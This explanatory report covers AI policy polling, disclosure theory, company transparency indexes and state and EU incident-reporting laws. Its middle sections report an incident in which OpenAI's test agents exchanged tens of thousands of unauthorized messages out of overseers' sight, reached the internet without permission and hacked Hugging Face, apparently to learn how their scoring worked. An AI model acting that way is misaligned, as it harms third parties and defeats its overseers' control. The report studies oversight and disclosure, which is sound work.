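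Philip Converse had called answers like these "non-attitudes", and they help explain why so many of the answers he studied seemed to change at random. But people who give such answers aren't necessarily making things up. Schuman and Presser thought many guessed what a bill would do from its name and then gave a sincere opinion of their guess. Someone who has never heard of preemption can also give a sincere opinion on IFS's question, which describes the proposal in plain words. Her answer is decent evidence of whether she likes the idea of blocking state laws, but it can't show what she thinks of an actual bill with exceptions and federal duties attached.

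John Zaller offered a more general explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that on most issues, most people hold a mix of considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, rather than a settled opinion, and they answer a survey based on whichever considerations come to mind. The phrase "50 individual states mandating" brings to mind confusion and paperwork, while "block states from regulating" brings to mind the federal government taking power away from states.

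Question wording should affect people's answers more when they know less, as a simple example shows. Suppose a voter knows one reason to support preemption and one to oppose it, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first. She supports it half the time. If the question mentions a new reason in favor, two of her three reasons favor preemption, and her chance of supporting it rises to 67%. For a lawyer who already knows ten reasons on each side, the same addition raises the chance from 50% to only 52%.

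The evidence for this prediction is weaker than one might expect. In 1988 Schuman and Jon Krosnick examined many experiments on question wording and order, and found that people with strong or confident attitudes were usually swayed about as easily as everyone else. So a wording effect doesn't prove that people had no opinion. Some effects are also small. In November, TechNet showed about half of its sample a statement that "individual states" shouldn't control AI development for the whole country, and the rest a version about "large states like California or Texas". Naming the states raised disagreement from 17% to 23%, but a clear majority agreed with each version.

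Campaigners still choose their words carefully. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 63% of likely voters polled in Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district opposed her efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic risk. If the pollster described her bill in those terms, the result isn't surprising, because few people want weaker protection against catastrophes. TechNet could probably have found a majority for the same bill by describing it as a national standard.

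Opinions on AI are somewhat stable. Annenberg asked the same people in winter and summer 2026 whether they would support new data centers in their area, and their answers correlated at 0.55. Random answers would correlate at about zero, and the same people's reports of how often they used AI correlated at 0.66. But a local data center is much easier to picture than preemption, and Annenberg asked only once who should take the lead on regulation, so its data can't show whether those answers are stable.

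### Do the errors cancel out?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the best-known defense of polls in *The Rational Public* (1992). They accepted that individuals often know little and answer erratically, but argued that random errors cancel out across a large sample, so the overall result reflects the public's real preferences. They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words over half a century. Answers to more than half of the questions showed no significant change, and when opinion changed, the change usually made sense given the news.

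The preemption polls pass this test of stability. Between June and November 2025, opposition in the IFS polls went from 55% to 57%, and TechNet's first answer stayed at 71%. Yet the two groups' results support opposite political positions. A slanted question can also give a stable result, if its wording brings the same considerations to mind each time.

Random answers can't explain TechNet's 71% majority, because they make a majority look smaller than it is. If 30% of respondents had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have added 15 points to each side, and the others would have split 56 to 14, or 80% to 20%. A slanted question or a shared mistake like Denise's pushes many people the same way, so a larger sample won't remove its effect.

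Larry Bartels (1996) and Scott Althaus (1998) tried to estimate what people would want if they were better informed. They couldn't simply look at the best-informed respondents, who are richer, better educated and more often male than the public as a whole, and so may want different things for other reasons. They started from a statistical model in which knowledge can affect each kind of person differently:

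support = f(traits) + knowledge × g(traits)

Traits include age, sex, income and education, f is what people with those traits want when they know very little, and g is how much their views differ from that when they know a lot. (The models used also keep the prediction between 0% and 100%.) They then predicted how each person would answer with the same traits but the highest level of knowledge, and averaged the predictions.

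Here is an invented example in which 60% of voters have no college degree.

| Group | Share of voters | Share well informed | Support for preemption if poorly informed | Support if well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Degree | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

An ordinary poll would find 44% support for preemption. If every voter were well informed, support would be slightly lower, at 42% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%). Support is 50% among voters who are already well informed, but most of them have degrees, so their higher support doesn't show that learning more makes people favor preemption.

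Bartels applied the method to presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed. He estimated that full information would have changed the average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences canceled out, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two. Althaus found an average gap of about seven points between actual and fully informed opinion on policy questions. By his estimate, a better-informed public would be more progressive on many social questions and more conservative about the size of government.

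These are predictions about people who never received the information, and they may be wrong if people who follow politics differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure, such as curiosity or trust in institutions. People with general political knowledge can also lack the facts that matter for a particular policy. In an experiment published in 2001, Martin Gilens told some people that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid took less than one cent of each dollar the government spent. This information made them less keen on building prisons or cutting aid.

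Neither the TechNet poll nor the Demand Progress poll included factual questions about AI laws, so nobody can use them to estimate what an informed public would think of preemption.

### What high scorers think about advanced AI

The closest available evidence is a survey that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, commissioned from the polling firm Bryson Gillette. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm asked 2,000 American adults whether AI could already do things such as recommend films or deceive people, and if not, when it might. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scored 16 of each person's answers and rated people with 12 or more correct as high scorers (24% of the sample), those with 8 to 11 as moderate (61%), and the rest as low (15%).

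Respondents then read a description of "superhuman AI" that would far exceed the best human performance at nearly every mental task. Among high scorers, 72% thought companies should never develop it, or only after confirming it is safe and controllable, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. Only 13% of high scorers wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible, compared with 23% of low scorers.

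For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, the firm reports that 71% of high scorers, 58% of moderate scorers and 45% of low scorers were cautious. The 71% looks like an error, because the published answers of high scorers add up to 109%, and the total for all adults fits only if about 62% of high scorers were cautious. That share would still be well above the figure for low scorers but close to the figure for moderate scorers.

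The way the firm measured knowledge may explain part of the pattern. It counted people as correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent a shutdown. Fewer than half got the first right, and even fewer got the second right. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would get both right without knowing the evidence, and would also be more likely to want strict limits. A score based only on harmless abilities, like translation, would be a fairer test of whether people who know more about AI are more cautious about it.

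Low scorers were also less likely to agree with arguments on either side. For example, 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have been answering carelessly, which would lower both their scores and their agreement with any argument. High scorers were also older and more likely to have a degree, and the firm, unlike Bartels and Althaus, didn't adjust for these differences. So the survey can't show that learning about AI makes people more cautious. The sponsor wants more caution, so it had an incentive to publicize the comparison.

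By contrast, 46% of people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Polls can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what informed people want, depending on whether they measure knowledge by self-rating or by test.

### Giving people information first

Another approach is to inform people before asking their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on a proposal, shows them arguments for and against it, and then asks what they think of it. Experts from each side review the material beforehand, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

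The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in summer 2025. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before general use. Respondents rated five arguments for it and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, but between 59% and 69% also found each opposing argument convincing. After weighing these arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

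Many people therefore found both sides convincing and still wanted the tests. For example, 84% were convinced by a story about software that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, and 62% by the reply that existing laws make companies liable, so at least 46% found both convincing. Support after hearing five opposing arguments is stronger evidence than agreement with a single sentence, although the briefing had compared the tests to those for new drugs before the arguments began, and the arguments in favor always came first.

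The result has been consistent. In February 2026, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 78% of 2,509 adults favored a similar proposal. That May and June, support for it ranged from 71% to 85% across 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. But the program asked people about the tests only after briefing them on both sides, and it had no comparison group that went without the briefing, so its figures can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

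A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change as they learn about an issue. Researchers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should treat their users, a very different question from whether Congress should override state AI laws.

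Some AI researchers have complained that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in a 2025 paper. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

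Because participants read the headlines and reported their worries in the same survey, the experiments don't show how long the effect lasted, and it could have been brief. When Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomized the timing of television advertisements in Texas in 2006, the ads moved voters strongly, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. TechNet's poll found a five-point shift minutes after voters were given the arguments that produced it, and no one polled those voters again.

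None of the proposals in the Program for Public Consultation's 2026 surveys concerned preemption, but a fair briefing on it wouldn't be hard to write. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate in Washington at the start of December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a bill that would override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules cost small companies the most and could drive some services out of certain states. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to pass a federal law that matched the strongest state protections. A voter who had read all three arguments could reasonably support preemption in one bill and oppose it in another, depending on what the federal rules required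 and how long state laws would be overridden.

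## What can outsiders find out about how AI companies behave?

Outsiders can write a fair briefing on preemption because the bills are public. A briefing on how OpenAI tests its models, or on what it did when a test went wrong, is harder to write because the company holds most of the evidence. Economists have a theory of when companies will publish such evidence voluntarily, and it predicts more disclosure than one might expect.

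### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory in 1981. They assume that a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can't lie but can stay silent, and buyers know all this.

Suppose three AI companies have each run the same safety test. Company A scored 90, B scored 45 and C scored 30. Customers know only that any company is equally likely to have scored 90, 45 or 30, and they value its model by the score they expect. If nobody publishes, they expect 55 from everyone. A publishes, since 90 beats 55. Customers then realize that a silent company must have scored 45 or 30, which lowers their estimate to 37.5, so B publishes too. Everyone can now tell that C scored 30, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

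Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for AI, outsiders would assume that a company that withheld its test results had the worst results in the industry.

Unraveling fails if customers can't check the scores. B and C would then claim 90 too, and customers would go back to expecting 55 from every company, including A, whose score really is 90.

It also fails if customers don't know whether a company has a score to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a company has run the test. A customer then starts with six equally likely cases: a model that would score 90, 45 or 30, either tested or untested. If the company is silent, she can rule out only the tested 90, because that company would have published its score. She therefore expects 48, the average of the other five cases. B is now better off staying silent, and customers overestimate C by 18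 points. A company that never ran the test loses a little, because customers expect 48 from it instead of 55.

Finally, customers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and then another player guessed it. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while the player who saw the number earned more when the guess was high. Those players reported high numbers and hid low ones, and guessers who heard nothing guessed too high. Guessers became more suspicious when the experimenters told them the true number after every round, but voters rarely get that kind of feedback about AI companies.

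### How much developers publish

The longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. The researchers asked each company to write its own report, and compiled the information themselves for six that didn't. An October 2026 article in Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, still treated this edition as the current one.

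The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 2023 average of 37. Companies changed less than this drop implies, because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged under 22, and without them the overall average would have been about 49.

But some of the decline is real. Several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The scores depend a good deal on this cooperation. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of about 17 indicators each because the researchers asked for it.

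OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Of the six companies the index has covered every year, these two were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not disclose even basic facts about their main models, such as size and design.

The results help show which of the conditions for unraveling fail. A developer certainly knows how much computing power it used to train a model and roughly where its training data came from, so Dye's explanation can't account for silence on these subjects. Yet they are among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Either the audience doesn't hold the silence against the companies, or publishing would harm them, for instance by helping competitors or copyright lawyers.

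Companies publish plenty of test results, but outsiders can't easily check them. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score could partly result from the model having been trained on the answers.

The public is also badly placed to be suspicious when a company leaves something out, because people may never have heard of the company. Few American voters recognize xAI's name, for example. Corporate customers are more demanding. A bank can refuse to buy a model until the supplier answers its questions. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models, and one of them, IBM, scored 95 overall. These scores fit the theory,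 although companies like IBM may also have less to hide, since they aren't competing to build the most capable models.

Five large companies that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. In the theory, companies in the middle keep publishing because customers would otherwise mistake them for the worst. These five seem to disclose enough already that customers don't make that mistake.

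### Reviews of safety documents

The transparency index barely covers whether a company's safety promises are any good, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge this. A panel of seven experts read evidence on nine companies and graded them on 37 indicators, using a scale from A+ to F.

| Developer | Change in transparency score, 2024–2025 | Safety grade overall, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing | Published a whistleblowing policy |
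|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google | −6 | C | B− | No |
| Meta | −29 | D+ | D+ | No |
| xAI | first scored in 2025, at 14 | F | D | No |

OpenAI does much better here than in the transparency index. The two measure different things, and a company can disclose a lot about its safety tests but almost nothing about its training data. The information-sharing grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which is much evidence of what it discloses.

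The institute campaigns for regulation, and so do some of the panelists. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades, because a panel less worried about the risks might have raised every grade without changing who came first.

Some of the findings don't depend on anyone's view of the risks. Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks rarely included numerical thresholds. Without one, outsiders can't tell from a developer's test results whether it should have strengthened its safeguards. Almost none of the companies had an independent review of their safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of the outsiders who tested their models, and the panel thought this limited the testers' independence.

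OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a new model. It said that some outside tests finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while. The panel criticized OpenAI for this, which it could do only because OpenAI had disclosed the practice. Companies that don't disclose the same practice escape criticism, which is the reverse of what Grossman and Milgrom expected.

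System cards and model cards, which are shorter, have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the cards of models that anyone can download. Many of the safety sections warn in general terms that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested it or when its safeguards fail. How often a card uses words related to safety depends more on which company wrote it than on how popular the model is. Meta and Google use such words often, and the Chinese developer Qwen uses them less. These word counts can't show which company tested more carefully, because a longer warning may only reflect a more cautious legal department.

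### How long outsiders waited in 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect that summer's incidents. The dates of those incidents allow a more direct measure of openness, the disclosure lag, which is the time between an event at a company and the day a given outside audience learns of it.

The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the table measures the lag from 13 July. The dates in the last three rows are provisional. Where a row gives only a month, the lag is a range.

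| Event | Who learned of it, and when | Lag | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Public, 16 July | 3 days | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI's part in the intrusion | Hugging Face, 20 July | 7 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's part in the intrusion | Public, 21 July | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Detailed account of the intrusion | Public, 26 August | 44 days | OpenAI and outside evaluators |
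| First unauthorized message between OpenAI's agents, 12 May | Public, 5 August | 85 days | OpenAI |
| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days | Unclear |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests, from April | Public, 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Google's incident, May | Public, September | 93 to 152 days | Journalists, then confirmed by Google |

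A lag can mean that a company hid something or didn't know about it. Of OpenAI's eight days, six passed before it noticed the suspicious activity and two more before it told the public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Someone who took OpenAI's silence on 17 July as a sign of guilt would have been right that the company was responsible, but wrong to think it already knew.

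This is Dye's condition in practice, but it is hard to say when OpenAI "knew". In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the tests, and they advised that it needn't stop. Another alert followed on 5 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the messages or what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing the signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When OpenAI knew also matters legally, because California's reporting deadline runs from the day of discovery.

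Hugging Face, the victim, had the shortest lag in the table. It had a strong reason to look closely at its own servers, and it published a notice before it knew whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from activity in OpenAI's own systems, so the company might have traced the attack without Hugging Face's notice, but nobody can know whether it would then have gone public within two days.

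Where no victim came forward quickly, disclosure seems to have taken about three months or more, though there are too few cases to establish a pattern. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed. Their delays are still growing, so the true average delay is longer than the average for the known cases.

### What victims and evaluators can see

Different kinds of outside sources see different parts of an incident. Hugging Face could examine what the agents had done on its servers, and its report helped to confirm OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that a Hugging Face employee who worked on it had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a victim can't see the developer's records, so Hugging Face couldn't have discovered by itself what OpenAI was testing or what its staff had noticed in May.

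Outside evaluators can see some of those records if the developer lets them. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

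Wijk and colleagues also corrected the public account of why the models broke in. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that they did it to get the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scoring worked, so hiding the test's answers wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

The terms left out most of what a voter or senator might want to know about OpenAI's own conduct. The evaluators looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). That period excluded the events in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and response. The evaluators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its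 claims. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did but has to rely on OpenAI's account of what its managers knew.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the evaluators' report. The report therefore opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can't see what is missing, but they know that the evaluators have seen it and judged that it wouldn't change the findings. This assurance is useful only if readers trust the evaluators, who may want the company to invite them back.

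On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted developers to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has, and wanted a law to force developers to do so if they refused.

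According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. Even evaluators who only test a model before its release need more than the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers at least tell them which subjects the training data left out, which safeguards are in place and what the company's own tests found, including results that conflict.

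### Staff who speak up

Employees can see things that a visitor can't, such as how a manager reacted to a warning or which tests nobody ran. Members of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behavior in late May knew something in June that the public learned only in August, though they may not have recognized its importance. An employee usually knows one part of a company well and may misjudge what people in other parts are doing.

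AI companies often keep their whistleblowing policies secret. By the summer of 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed some of their arrangements, either in answers to the Future of Life Institute or in related documents. This was an improvement on the institute's earlier assessment, when only OpenAI had published its full policy. OpenAI had done so after journalists reported that it restricted what people could say against the company.

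The panel found that the policies covered how to report a concern better than what happens next. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some of the later steps, such as standards for investigating a complaint. A policy also doesn't guarantee that a company follows it. The panel thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but criticized the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging it.

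DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some panelists counted this slightly in their favor, while others thought there was nothing to judge. Outsiders can't tell whether an absence of complaints means that staff are content or that they are afraid.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones because the company can no longer fire them. But they may still be bound by confidentiality agreements or own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since AI companies replace their models every few months. Those who leave in protest are probably more critical than those who stay, so their opinions are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks. Former employees' evidence is most useful when they can point to something others can check, such as a dated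 document or the name of a test.

### Why companies wait

Security is one good reason for developers to delay disclosure. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in software that other organizations use, and publishing the details before the flaws were fixed would have helped criminals. This justifies withholding how an attack worked, but not that it happened. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack while it was still working with the software's maker on a fix.

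Another reason to wait before publishing is that early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary, and a week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. It published its full findings only on 26 August. Waiting for a complete investigation avoids misleading people, which matters because many readers who see the first story never see the correction.

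METR responds that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts quickly, with a deeper one to follow. OpenAI's updates came close to this, although OpenAI itself chose which facts to publish. Speed also matters more to some audiences than to others. Denise loses little by waiting until August. She is unlikely to read the reports published then, which ran to 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from the evaluators (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). But another company whose login details the agents had found would want to know within hours.

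Legal risk is harder to defend as a reason for silence. Anything a company admits can help someone who sues it, so a careful lawyer will often advise it to say as little as possible. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added this kind of cost to the theory of disclosure. Suppose that publishing leads to lawsuits or helps competitors, and that this is as bad for a company as losing 20 points. Company B, which scored 45, would end up with 25 if it published. It does better by staying silent, even if customers assume the worst and treat its score as 30. Company A still publishes, because it ends up with 70, which is more than it could get by staying silent. The companies with the most worrying results are then the ones that stay silent, although those are the results outsiders most need to hear about.

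The commenter's comparison with plane crashes suggests one way to reduce that risk. US law prevents people who sue for damages after a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, so an airline has less to fear from helping the investigators. A similar rule for AI incidents would make cooperation less risky for developers, but they could still lose customers or receive another letter from Senator Hawley.

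## What must developers tell governments, and can officials use it?

A government can order a developer to report incidents, demand its records or test its models, without waiting for it to publish anything. Officials still start at a disadvantage, because the company knows what its models can do and what safeguards cost, while they have to pay to find out. Economists have studied the same problem in electricity and telephone regulation since 1982, when David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator can't see.

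### What it is worth to find out

Suppose a safeguard would prevent $30 million of expected harm. It has a 60% chance of costing the developer $10 million and a 40% chance of costing $50 million. The developer knows the actual cost but says it is $50 million either way.

If the official takes the developer's word, she never requires the safeguard and gains nothing. If she always requires it, the average cost is $26 million and the average gain is $4 million. If she could learn the true cost first, she would require the safeguard only when it was cheap, for an average gain of 0.6 × $20 million, or $12 million. Learning the true cost is therefore worth up to $8 million to her, the difference between $12 million and $4 million. If an investigation costs more than that, she should require the safeguard without one, even though she will sometimes be wrong.

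A reporting duty makes the company pay for most of the finding out, but the company has to have a reason to comply. A developer that cared only about money would report an incident if:

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of reporting

Suppose a developer considers only money, and reporting an incident would cost it $5 million in delays and legal trouble. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the developer would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, or $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, so a chance of being caught of just under 1% would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some employees would refuse to hide an incident, so California's penalty isn't worthless, but it can't do much by itself.

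### Too little information, or too much

An official who lacks the resources to investigate relies on what the company tells her. Even if she asks sensible questions and gets truthful answers, she may miss what matters because she doesn't know which test or log to ask about.

The law professor Wendy Wagner described nearly the opposite danger, which she called information capture, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). When a US agency writes a rule, it has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. Nothing limits how much a company can submit. Every extra page takes time for the agency to consider and for any other group that wants to reply. Groups with little money drop out, and the agency ends up discussing technical details with only those who can still follow them. This can happen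 without companies intending it, because careful lawyers put every argument on the record in case they need it in court.

Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency proposed the rules, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Industry also sent about 81% of the comments. The imbalance shows how one-sided an agency's information can be even when anyone is free to contribute. It doesn't prove that the rules were bad, since factory owners probably do have more to say about their own emissions.

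For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research and nine described "information management", or controlling what information policymakers receive. The experts mainly worried that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are counts of how many experts mentioned each channel, so they don't measure how much influence it had. The interviews also predate the state laws that now require companies to report.

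### The duties compared

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report to officials. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

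The EU requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

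| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Six companies made promises, none of them to report |
| What incidents | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | As in California | Serious incidents, including a single death or serious harm to health, property or rights | None |
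| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public body |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No deadline |
| What is published | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, by 2029; redacted audit reports | No general duty to publish incident reports | Nothing promised |
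| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| In force, December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 2027 | No, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Signed, but not binding |

The three state laws are weaker than they appear. They require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

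The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the company discovers an incident, but in New York and Illinois the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This makes it harder for a company to justify a delay by saying its investigation wasn't finished, which matters when staff notice something odd weeks before anyone works out what it means.

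The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage fell far short of the law's billion-dollar threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Some of what OpenAI's agents did might fit that description. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that leaving such attacks out was a mistake. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word.

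OpenAI now wants California to change the law too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face attack. But the passage Engadget quotes doesn't mention telling the state what developers find.

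### Short reports and long audits

Normally every three months, large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could be more useful to officials than the incident reports, because a company often uses a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it.

These filings are unlikely to overwhelm officials. If five large developers each filed four summaries a year in three states, that would be 60 documents a year, many of them presumably identical. Incident reports are even shorter. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

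The states have thus largely avoided Wagner's problem by asking for little, but this leaves officials more dependent on the company. None of the three laws expressly lets the office that receives the reports question a developer's staff, search its records or run its models. An official who doubts a two-paragraph statement can ask for more information or persuade the attorney general to investigate.

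Illinois has gone furthest to deal with this. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is following its own safety framework and the law's other transparency rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever the audit finds. An auditor can read thousands of pages so that officials don't have to, which addresses both worries if the auditor is competent and doesn't go easy on a client it hopes to keep.

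However, both the public and the state receive the audit report with redactions. The Act gives officials no right to see the full version, although its freedom-of-information exemption allows for the possibility that they may obtain it. An official could therefore learn that the auditor found a "material deviation" without learning what it was.

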